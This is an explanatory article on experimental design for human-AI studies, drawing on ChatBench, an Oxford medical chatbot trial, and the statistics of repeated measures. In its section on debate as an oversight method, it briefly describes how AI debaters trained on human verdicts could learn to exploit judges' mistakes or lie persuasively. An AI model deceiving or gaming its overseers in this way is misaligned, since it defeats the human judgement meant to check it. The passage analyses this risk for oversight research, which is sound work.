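# Experimental design when the human participant is part of the algorithm

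## What it means for a person to be part of the algorithm

Experimental design is the branch of statistics for planning a study so that its results can support its conclusions. Most tests of AI systems need little of it. A tester gives the system a fixed list of questions and counts the right answers, and anyone with the same list can repeat the count. This procedure misses a lot when the system's next move depends on what a person has just done, as in tutoring or ordinary chat. It misses even more in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, because some alignment methods use human judgement as a component. Testing a system that uses such a method means running an experiment on people as well as on software.

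*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two language models on the same 396 exam questions, with and without a human user. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the AI-alone test, which scores a system's answers to fixed inputs with no person taking part, each model received the full text of every question fifty times. Then 650 online workers each got a batch of the questions and a chat window, and could write whatever they liked to the model before choosing an answer. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the weaker Llama-3.1-8b in the AI-alone test. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the models, and to 5 points when they had first tried the question by themselves.

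Both models are old now and the percentages are dated, but how the gap shrank is more interesting. Only 34% of the conversations resembled the exam, with the person more or less copying out the question, the model answering, and the person submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but that people got wrong with its help. The model had given the correct answer in just 36% of those conversations. Usually the person had asked a slightly different question, often leaving out information that the problem needed. When the pair solved a question that the model nearly always failed alone, the model had produced the right answer in a little under half of the conversations, which suggests that something in the person's prompting had helped it.

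### The interaction loop

The cycle at work here is the interaction loop: the system's output shapes the person's next response, which shapes the system's next output. Some notation makes it easier to see what an AI-alone test leaves out. Let hₜ stand for everything in the conversation up to the moment when the system writes its t-th message, aₜ for that message, and rₜ₊₁ for the person's reply. Let u stand for whatever it is about the person that affects how they write, such as knowledge, patience and what they want from the exchange. Then:

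aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

rₜ₊₁ ~ ρ(· | hₜ, aₜ, u)

The sign ~ means "comes at random from" and the bar means "given". The rule π, which researchers call the system's policy, turns a history into a probability for each possible message, and ρ does the same for the person. If the person speaks first, the probability of a whole transcript is the product of the steps:

P(transcript) = ρ(r₁ | u) × π(a₁ | h₁) × ρ(r₂ | h₁, a₁, u) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

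Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, use a similar notation and describe the conversation as the joint product of the two parties. They add that people respond to their own earlier messages as well as to the system's, because it is harder to take back something they have already said. The idea appears earlier in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which recorded sessions as sequences of screen states and user actions. It found that, among models of the GPT-3 generation, the one that performed worst without users could match or beat the others with them. Work on software agents, such as *BACAM* (2026), uses the same product with a task environment in place of the person. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on imitating users, conditions the distribution of human conversation paths on the user's profile, the opening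 context and the assistant's policy.

An AI-alone test keeps a single factor, π(a | x), where x is a question the tester wrote in advance. Replaying stored conversations to a new system does not recover the other factors, because the person was replying to the old system, and a different aₜ would have led to a different rₜ₊₁.

A hypothetical example shows how including people can change which system scores higher. System A answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the full problem and 30% of the time when a detail is missing. Four in ten people leave out a detail, so with people A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. System B answers correctly 80% of the time with the full problem and 30% without it, but it asks for the missing detail, and three in four of the people it asks supply it. B scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 75%. B therefore scores nine points higher than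 A with people, despite scoring ten points lower on an exam that supplies the full problem.

There is some evidence that conversing with an AI helps people more than just seeing its answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied one statistical framework to the ChatBench data and to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people worked alone or saw a system's recommendation with an explanation but could not reply to it. In the older dataset, people with advice did worse than those without it on every item the system got wrong. In the ChatBench conversations, people improved on their unaided performance even on questions the model could not solve alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in their tasks and systems.

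The loop also matters for safety testing, because many harms are effects on the person. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, treat capability tests as necessary but insufficient, because a test can show that a system produces falsehoods, but whether they mislead anyone depends on who reads them and where. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, make the same point about manipulation, since finding manipulative language in a reply does not show whether it changed a decision. They also warn against equating "interactive" with "involving humans". By their definition, a study in which people rate single replies is static, while an automated test with a simulated user that adapts can be interactive.

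### User, judge, source of data

People enter the loop in three roles, and the roles create different problems for the experimenter.

The participants in ChatBench were users, meaning that they wanted something from the system and the outcome that mattered was theirs. Researchers can run such a study on a frozen system, one whose weights, prompts, tools and memory stay fixed, so that any change during the session is in the conversation or the person.

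A person can also be the judge, whose verdicts developers use to train or oversee the system. The best-known design is debate, an oversight method in which two debaters argue for different answers and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people as judges on scientific and technological topics that few of them would know. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The models had produced the debates beforehand, without seeing the judges' prior beliefs, and did not learn from the verdicts, so the experiments measured the judge without the feedback loop that training would add. Debaters trained on the verdicts would get better at whatever wins, including exploiting the judge's mistakes.

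The human component can limit the whole method. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, a person checks a model's claims round by round. The mathematical guarantees depend on one bound on how often a check lets a false claim through and another on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The second bound has to be measured, because no theorem supplies it.

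In the third role, the person supplies data that the system learns from during the study. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics trials, in which participants use a Bluetooth toothbrush for ten weeks. Before each morning and evening brushing, an algorithm decides whether an app sends them an encouraging message, and it keeps updating its decision rule using the brushing records of everyone in the trial. In the notation above, π now changes from one decision to the next, partly because of other participants' behaviour. Freezing the algorithm would solve this problem, but it would also remove what the trial is meant to test, because the learning algorithm is part of the treatment.

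One person can hold all three roles. Someone who asks a chatbot for help is a user, becomes a judge by rating the reply, and becomes a source of data when the developer trains on the rating.

### How the question entered alignment research

In February 2019, Irving and Askell of OpenAI argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that alignment needs experiments on people. They started from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so the alternative is to ask people many questions about which actions are better and train a system on the answers. If people answered reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning. But people have limited knowledge and biases, and their answers change with the wording of the question. For example, judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally" (OpenAI's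 announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists*, 2019). Whether a method that learns from human judgement works therefore depends on facts about people, and Irving and Askell held that only experiments could settle them.

Irving and Askell's main case was debate, which rests on the hope that the best way to win is to give true and useful answers. Whether it is depends on the judge. A judge who can follow arguments they could not have invented may reach answers they could not have found alone, but one who welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice will reward debaters for appealing to it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it. They said that this was intuition and that nobody knew which side people fall on.

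Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. This is a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person operates a machine that the participant believes is automatic, except that here nobody would hide the substitution. The paper lists criteria for choosing debate questions and describes an informal trial at OpenAI that shows the loop at work. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who hardly spoke. The layperson picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater could easily have cleared up but never learned of. In a second debate, on another question, the judge could interrupt throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly. These debates are not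 data, and Irving and Askell did not present them as such, but letting the judge interrupt put the judge's replies back into the history that the debaters were responding to.

They worried most that an experiment would make a scheme look successful when it in fact fails. Human debaters may be bad at lying because they are reluctant to do it or lack practice, and honesty would then win for a reason that does not carry over to a trained AI. But they also pointed out that alignment researchers, unlike most social scientists, are free to train the judges, select them, or give up on the kinds of question that people judge badly.

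Part of the proposal has lost its purpose because AI debaters now exist, as the experiments of Carro and colleagues show. Human stand-ins are no longer the only option. The argument about the judge still applies, since it does not depend on who is debating. Irving and Askell wrote, "The algorithms may change; humans will not". This is a fair reason to start early, although a participant can change a good deal during a single study.

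### Random assignment and potential outcomes

An experiment on people usually asks what difference some condition makes, for instance access to an AI assistant. The standard way to make this precise is to give every person two potential outcomes: the score they would get with the assistant and the score they would get without it. The effect on that person is the difference. Nobody can observe it directly, because each person ends up in one condition or the other. Take four invented people and a ten-point test:

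| Person | Without assistant | With assistant | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2 |

Suppose people choose for themselves, and C and D, who struggle, take the assistant. The researcher sees an average of 6.5 with it and 7.5 without, and wrongly concludes that the assistant does harm. Under random assignment, ability no longer affects who gets the assistant. The six ways to give it to two of the four people produce differences of 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, which average to 2, the true effect. Any single assignment can still give a difference far from 2, which is why studies need many more than four people.

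Randomisation lets researchers estimate the effect of what they assigned, which in a conversation may not be what they want to study. Fresh and Shin imagine a study of incivility in which a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so they have very different conversations under the same condition. The study can estimate the effect of being assigned the rude chatbot, but estimating the effect of a rude conversation requires further assumptions, because how rude the conversation became depended partly on the person.

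The table also relies on the no-interference assumption, which is that a person's outcome depends on their own condition and nobody else's. Without it, two columns would not be enough, because there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign two conditions to four people, and each person could score differently under every one. The assumption is reasonable for strangers who chat in separate sessions with a frozen system, but doubtful for classmates who swap prompts.

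In Oralytics, whether the no-interference assumption holds depends on how the treatment is defined. Zhang and colleagues adopt the assumption because participants have no contact with one another. Given a particular series of messages, one person's brushing does not depend on what the app sent to others. The brushing records still depend on one another, because the algorithm used everyone's data to choose each person's messages. The assumption is therefore plausible if the treatment is tonight's message, but it fails if the treatment is ten weeks with this algorithm, since the algorithm a person gets depends on who else enrolled.

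### Four kinds of validity

Randomisation guards against one family of mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a scheme that covers more families, taken from a 2002 book by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. The paper gives 33 guidelines for trials of how AI affects human performance. ChatBench can illustrate the scheme.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. ChatBench's participants answered questions someone else had written, for a bonus of ten cents per correct answer, so their accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a model helps people with their own problems.

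Internal validity concerns whether the condition caused the difference. Each participant got a randomly assigned model, so the comparison between models is sound. The comparison between working alone and working with AI is less secure, because the chat phase always came second and practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Riedl and Weidmann estimated those effects separately and concluded that, if anything, the order made the benefit of AI look slightly smaller than it was. Trials of AI also face specific threats to internal validity, such as control participants secretly using a chatbot or a provider updating the model partway through.

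External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and systems. A study of online workers answering exam questions with two models from 2024 is a narrow basis for generalizing, and the guidelines advise treating any single study as evidence about one configuration.

Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which the data support the claim. The released ChatBench data contain 7,336 conversations from about 800 people, roughly nine each. Treating these conversations as independent observations could make the results look more certain than they are. The guidelines also require a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, compared with the customary 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment did nothing. The gain that Carro and colleagues found for human judges of debate has a p-value of 0.028, which meets the customary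 threshold but not the stricter one.

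## What exactly is being measured: the system, the person or the pair

On ChatBench's moral reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8b got 49% right in the AI-alone test. People who used it got 72%, while people working alone and people who used GPT-4o both got 79%. Llama could be described as a weak system that people compensate for (its users scored 23 points above the model alone), as a system that doesn't help people (its users scored 7 points below people working alone), or as a slightly worse choice than GPT-4o (its users scored 7 points below GPT-4o's), though both 7-point gaps are small enough to be chance. Each description concerns a different estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, stated before the method of estimating it.

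### Four estimands

Let V(s) be the share of fixed test questions that system s answers correctly with no person taking part. Let Y(s) be the score a person would get with system s, and Y(0) the score the same person would get in the control condition. E is the average over the people and tasks the study is about.

| Estimand | Definition | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System accuracy | V(s) | How often is the system right when a tester writes the input? |
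| Pair performance | E[Y(s)] | How well do people do with the system? |
| Access effect | E[Y(s)] − E[Y(0)] | How much better or worse do people do because they have it? |
| Policy effect | E[Y(s)] − E[Y(s′)] | What changes if people get system s rather than system s′? |

The term "policy effect" comes from Fresh and Shin. Safety researchers usually call the access effect "human uplift". For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run studies of it. Some of the studies the interviewees discussed gave the control group basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. An access effect means little unless the reader knows what the control group was given.

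The two hypothetical systems from the previous section show how the estimands can rank systems differently. System A scored 90% alone and 66% with people. System B, which asks for missing details, scored 80% alone and 75% with people. Suppose each developer runs its own trial on similar people. A's developer gives its control group no help, and the group scores 40%. B's developer lets its control group search the web, and the group scores 60%.

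| Estimand | System A | System B | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System accuracy | 90% | 80% | A |
| Pair performance | 66% | 75% | B |
| Access effect, from separate trials | +26 points | +15 points | A |
| Policy effect, B rather than A | | +9 points | B |

A scores higher on the exam and has the larger published benefit, but people would do better with B. The access effects favor A only because the control groups differ. In a single trial with a shared control group that scores c, B's access effect would exceed A's by (75 − c) − (66 − c) = 9, whatever c is. Pair performance, access effects and the policy effect would then all rank B first, and only system accuracy could rank A first.

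People who have access to a system may not use it, so the effect of access can also differ from the effect of use. If 60% of them use it and gain 10 points, while the rest gain nothing, the average effect of access is 6 points. A developer deciding whether to release a product may want the 6-point estimate, while a teacher deciding whether to require it may want one closer to 10. ChatBench required at least one message per question, so its results are closer to the effect of required use.

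Pair performance also depends on who the people are. Riedl and Weidmann separated ChatBench participants' ability to solve problems alone from their ability to work with an AI, and found that both contributed substantially to the joint score. The joint score therefore describes a system together with a population, and the same system could score differently with other users.

### How far the exam missed in ChatBench

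Chang and colleagues designed ChatBench to compare the system, the person and the pair on the same questions. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. For those nine, the study randomly assigned participants either to use the chatbot immediately or to answer each question unaided first. The second condition shows how the chatbot changed a person's answer to the same question. In that condition, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong.

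The researchers also ran the AI-alone test in different formats. In the letter-only format, common on public leaderboards, the model must reply with a single letter from A to D. In the free-text format, it can answer the same question in any form, and another model extracts its choice. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, the model's accuracy differed from the pair's by an average of 21 percentage points in the letter-only format and 10 in the free-text format. About half of the apparent effect of adding people therefore came from the letter-only format, which no user would impose.

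The free-text results, with people who could use the chatbot immediately, were as follows (in percent):

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People alone | People with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary maths | 99 | 78 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| High school maths | 85 | 41 | 70 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| College maths | 73 | 28 | 52 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
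| Conceptual physics | 97 | 55 | 84 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Moral reasoning | 72 | 73 | 79 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

(The two "people alone" columns differ because different participants got each model.)

The gap between a model's exam score alone and its score with people varied by model and subject, so no fixed correction would convert one into the other. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama scored about the same as Llama alone in mathematics and far above Llama alone in moral reasoning. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that people make questions vaguer but also catch some of the model's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes to catch.

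Accuracy on individual questions was even harder to predict. The correlation between a question's free-text accuracy and its accuracy with people was about 0.45. Some of the shortfall is noise, since only a few people answered each question, but Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two accuracies had come from the same distribution. The exam was even worse at predicting how much people would gain from the chatbot, with a correlation of about 0.26.

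The interface probably widened the gap by blocking copying and pasting, so participants had to put the question in their own words. Chang and colleagues argue that people with a real question usually have it in their heads and have nothing to paste, and that the free-text test already covers anyone who does paste. That is reasonable if the estimand concerns people with their own questions, but the free-text figure may be a better guide for students with a worksheet open in another window.

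### Where the diagnosis was lost in the Oxford trial

Medicine is a harder test because patients often don't know which facts matter. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) summarise their randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. The paper on the trial first appeared as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some got GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines.

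When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, participants using a model named one in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% in the control group. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, and participants using them did so 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. For diagnosis, then, system accuracy was very high, but the access effect was about −12 points. The control group used search engines and similar sources, so the trial doesn't show how people would have done with no help.

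The transcripts give a rough idea of where relevant diagnoses were lost. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario, but in 65.7% of its conversations with participants. At most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate fell by about 29 percentage points from the full-scenario test to the conversations, and by at least 31 more from the conversations to the final answers.

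The first loss came partly from what people left out. VentureBeat describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who told Command R+ about severe stomach pain and vomiting after a takeaway, but not where the pain was. It suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Wording also mattered. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, two participants with a scenario about bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. When one reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", GPT-4o correctly advised urgent care. When the other reported a "terrible headache", it suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

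The second loss happened when people had to choose among suggestions. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that the models offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, and that participants adopted 1.33, of which only about a third were correct. Blackburn (2025) reports in *Bot-ched advice* that the right diagnosis often came up at some point, but that participants no longer considered it a real possibility by the end. This was less of a problem in ChatBench, where the model usually hadn't given people the right answer when they failed on questions that GPT-4o always got right alone. ChatBench used multiple-choice questions, so people could copy down one answer rather than judge between several possible illnesses.

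The exact percentages may not carry over to current assistants. The models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. Participants reached them through a programming interface, without the instructions that consumer products add, and were acting out a script rather than feeling ill. An assistant that asked where the pain was might have avoided the gallstones error. The 94.9% would still be a poor guide to how well such an assistant works with users, because a written scenario already contains the answer to that question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) mainly criticizes medical benchmarks for starting from a well-described case, which skips the work of turning a vague worry into a usable description.

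### The treatment is the way of responding

The two headache participants received opposite advice even though they were in the same experimental condition. A leaflet trial can assign the same text to everyone in a condition, but a chatbot trial assigns a policy, and the text each participant sees depends on both that policy and what the participant wrote. Even two people who typed the same thing could see different replies, because the system generates replies partly at random.

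Some studies hold the system's text constant by generating its replies in advance, as Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*. Such a study measures the effect of reading those replies, which is a legitimate estimand, but it cannot show what happens when a participant describes a pain without saying where it is and the system asks.

Randomly assigning policies is enough to estimate the policy effect, even if the researcher doesn't know which conversations each policy tends to produce. But as Fresh and Shin point out, the effect is an average over very different conversations. It doesn't show which part of the system's behaviour made the difference, so researchers are tempted to look for that part by comparing transcripts.

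In a hypothetical trial, a researcher assigns 200 people to system A and 200 to system B, which asks follow-up questions. In each group, 100 people are persistent and have long conversations whichever system they get. The other 100 are hasty and have short conversations with A but long ones with B, because they answer its questions.

| | With A | Correct with A | With B | Correct with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
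| 100 persistent people | long chats | 80 | long chats | 85 |
| 100 hasty people | short chats | 40 | long chats | 55 |
| All 200 | | 120 (60%) | | 140 (70%) |

B is better for both persistent and hasty people, and 10 points better overall. The researcher can't tell which people are which. Because short chats might show a lack of effort, the researcher compares only the long ones. A's long chats all come from persistent people, who score 80%. B's come from both kinds of people, who together score 70%, so B now looks 10 points worse than A.

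Randomisation made the 200 people in each condition comparable, but selecting on chat length undid that because B had changed who had long chats. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Controlling for chat length in a regression can cause the same bias, and so can dropping participants afterwards for low-effort conversations.

Comparing people within one condition is no safer. When B drew hasty people into longer conversations, their accuracy rose by 15 points. From A's users alone, one might expect a gain of 40 points, because their accuracy is 80% in long chats and 40% in short ones.

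The same difficulty arises with tone. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) considers a service whose clients tend to feel better after talking to agents who use positive language. The language may help, but the circumstances of a conversation can also affect how the agent talks and how the client feels afterwards. For instance, an easy problem could make both of them more cheerful.

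In the notation of the previous section, a trait of the person, u, affects their messages r, which make up the history h, which affects the system's next message a. The same trait also affects the outcome Y directly:

u → r → h → a, and u → Y

People who received different messages therefore tend to differ themselves. Riedl and Weidmann found some evidence for this in ChatBench, where participants with a better "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants, got better responses from the AI. Comparing participants who received good responses with those who received bad ones would mix the value of the responses with the participants' skill in getting them.

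To measure the effect of a particular message, a researcher has to randomise that message. For example, the software could choose at random between asking a question and giving an answer at the third turn, so that people with the same history are equally likely to get either. This removes the selection problem, but Fresh and Shin describe another that remains. A message written to be more civil may also sound more expert, so randomising it measures the effect of the whole message, not of civility alone. Researchers can split participants by something measured before assignment, such as their unaided score, without creating the selection problem, because the system can't have changed it. They can also treat the length or tone of the conversations as an outcome, compared across everyone in each condition.

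### When an AI-alone test is enough

Many developers would reply that studies with people are too much trouble if the aim is only to find the better model. An AI-alone test is cheap and anyone can repeat it the day a new model comes out, whereas a study with people needs new participants each time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues imagined reviewers asking for results on another model, and said that such a study is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun."

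ChatBench partly supports this reply. The exam exaggerated GPT-4o's lead, but people with GPT-4o still did at least as well as people with Llama in all five subjects. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) rated 17 models on teamwork and found a correlation of 0.92 with a public index of general capability. But the index was much less useful among models of similar capability. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were within one point of each other on the index and 11 points apart on teamwork, and the model with the highest index score came fourth on teamwork. A teamwork rating doesn't directly measure what a member of the public achieves with a model, but the pattern is what one would expect if capability matters a great deal and other qualities separate models of similar capability.

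If expected pair performance is the same increasing function g of system accuracy for every system s, so that E[Y(s)] = g(V(s)), then ranking systems by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by expected pair performance. Assuming a shared g is fairly safe when one system is far more accurate than the other and the two behave alike in conversation. The assumption fails for systems A and B above, because B gets more information out of people and so has a different g.

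The models' ranking may also depend on which outcome the test measures. In the Oxford trial's AI-alone results, as The Decoder reports them, Llama 3 came first at naming conditions (99.2%) and last at recommending the right action (48.8%). GPT-4o was best at recommending actions (64.7%). A developer choosing among the three without testing them with people would first have to decide which outcome matters more to patients.

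Many decisions also need more than a ranking of models. A company choosing between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone needs to know how much worse its users would do with the small one. In ChatBench that gap was 9 points or less, compared with 25 on the exam. A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs to know the access effect. All three models in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when tested alone, but people did worse with them than with a search engine, which no ranking of the models could have shown.

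AI-alone tests can get closer to real use if the inputs resemble what people write. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which some descriptions included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by about 12 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest first running human experiments to find which features of a system's behaviour affect people, then testing new systems for those features automatically. This keeps most of the speed of a benchmark, but the results are valid only while those features still affect people in the same way. An effect found with assistants that wait for the user to supply every detail, for example, would need to be checked again with assistants that ask questions.

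## Repeated answers from the same people on the same tasks

Collecting 25 judgements from each of 40 people gives 1,000 judgements, but less information than one judgement from each of 1,000 people. A lenient person tends to be lenient throughout, and a careless reader misses things in most of what they read. A researcher who has seen a few of a person's answers can partly predict the rest, so each further answer adds less information than one from somebody new.

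*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an invented pet-food trial. Each day for 28 days, a cat gets one recipe in the morning and another in the evening. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of the first recipe and 107.2 grams of the second, and a test that treats the 56 meals as unrelated gives a p-value of 0.09. But only seven cats take part, so the trial gives much weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 unrelated meals would.

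### The design effect

The size of the problem depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of total variance that lies between people. Suppose each answer has variance σ² and any two answers from the same person have correlation ρ. The sum of one person's m answers has variance mσ² from the answers themselves and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

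(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without the bracket, this would be the formula for independent answers. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. For 40 people with 25 answers each and an intraclass correlation of 0.1:

design effect = 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

effective sample size = 1,000 / 3.4 ≈ 294

The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, is √3.4 ≈ 1.8 times what a researcher would calculate by treating the answers as independent. Each additional answer from the same people adds less information. If the 40 people give 100 answers each, their 4,000 answers are equivalent to about 367 independent ones, and the effective sample size cannot exceed 40/0.1 = 400 however many answers they give. Recruiting another 40 people and collecting 25 answers from each of the 80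 would raise it to 588.

Tests of AI alone have the same problem when their questions come in groups. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for grouping made the standard error 3.05 times larger on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. This is a design effect of about 9.3, so the questions gave as much information as roughly 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error grew by 10%. A researcher can't tell from the number of answers alone how much the grouping matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report intraclass correlations, which helps with this.

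The design effect in this form applies to an average, or to a comparison in which each person gets only one condition. When each person works under both conditions, subtracting one score from the other cancels out the person's general ability. Differences between people then matter only to the extent that the effect itself varies from person to person. For example, a participant who scores equally high under both conditions doesn't skew the comparison, but one who does unusually well under only the second condition can.

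### Tasks are a sample too

Recruiting more people doesn't make up for using too few tasks. The classic argument comes from research on language. Suppose a psychologist finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. With enough participants, the psychologist can be confident that other people would also recognise those nouns faster than those verbs. But the nouns might be unusually easy, and 20 different nouns might show no advantage.

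*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) traces the argument to a 1964 paper by Coleman, but Herbert Clark made it influential in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Fixed effects belong to the specific conditions a researcher wants to compare, such as two systems, while random effects belong to things the study only samples, such as people. Clark objected that psychologists sampled their words but analysed them as if those were the only words.

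Clark proposed a statistic, min-F′, that accounted for the sampling of both people and words. According to Barr and colleagues, many researchers thought it too cautious, and the field settled on running two tests instead. One test averaged over words to get a score for each person, and the other averaged over people to get a score for each word. Researchers accepted a result if both tests were significant. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that either test alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

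Judd, Westfall and Kenny took up the problem outside language research in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), where the samples were often photographs of faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, then worked out the analysis for a whole family of designs. When every person responds to every task, people and tasks are "crossed" random effects. For P people and Q tasks, the variance of the overall average is:

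σ²ₚ/P + σ²_q/Q + σ²ₑ/(PQ)

Here σ²ₚ is the variance between people, σ²_q is the variance between tasks, and σ²ₑ is everything else, including the luck of a particular person on a particular task. Take a right-or-wrong outcome with an average of 50%, so that the total variance is 0.25, and suppose it splits into 0.02 for people, 0.04 for tasks and 0.19 for the rest. With 200 people and 10 tasks, the variance is:

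0.02/200 + 0.04/10 + 0.19/2,000 = 0.0001 + 0.004 + 0.000095 ≈ 0.0042

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.065 or 6.5 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the ten tasks. The table shows the effect of changing the design.

| People | Tasks in the study | Tasks per person | Answers | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 6.5 |
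| 400 | 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 4,000 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.4 |

Doubling the number of people barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of tasks reduces it to 4.6 points. The design in the last row reduces it further without giving anyone more work, because each person gets ten tasks from a pool of 100. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when responding is tiring. If writing 100 tasks is impractical, they suggest dividing the participants into groups and giving each group its own small set.

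A researcher who accounted for repeated answers from the same people but ignored the sampling of tasks would get a standard error of only 1.4 points for the first row. That is correct for estimating how well people in general would do on those ten tasks, but it is less than a quarter of the correct standard error for estimating how well they would do on tasks of that kind.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

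Most studies estimate a difference between conditions, and using the same tasks in both removes the effect of task difficulty, because a hard task is hard for both groups. But a system can help more on some tasks than on others. In ChatBench, people with GPT-4o were ahead of people with Llama by 6 points in elementary maths and 17 points in conceptual physics, though some of the gap between those two figures is due to chance.

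This variation, the task-by-condition variance, takes the place of σ²_q. Suppose half the people get system A, half get system B, and everyone does all the tasks. Let σ²_δ be the variance across tasks of the true difference between the systems. The variance of the estimated difference is:

σ²_δ/Q + 4σ²ₚ/P + 4σ²ₑ/(PQ)

(The 4s appear because each group contains only half the people and both groups contribute error. Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their task-by-condition variance a quarter of σ²_δ.)

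If the difference between the systems varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, then σ²_δ = 0.01. With the other numbers as before, 200 people and 10 tasks give a standard error of 4.2 points. Doubling the number of people reduces it to 3.7 points, and doubling the number of tasks instead reduces it to 3.3. Tasks matter less than they did for a single average, but with only ten tasks the standard error can't fall below 3.2 points, however many people take part.

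The Oxford medical trial used only ten scenarios to estimate the effect of access on diagnosis, which was about −12 points. If the true effect varied between illnesses with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of scenarios alone would give the estimate for illnesses in general a standard error of 15/√10 ≈ 4.7 points. The harm would probably still be real, but its size would be quite uncertain.

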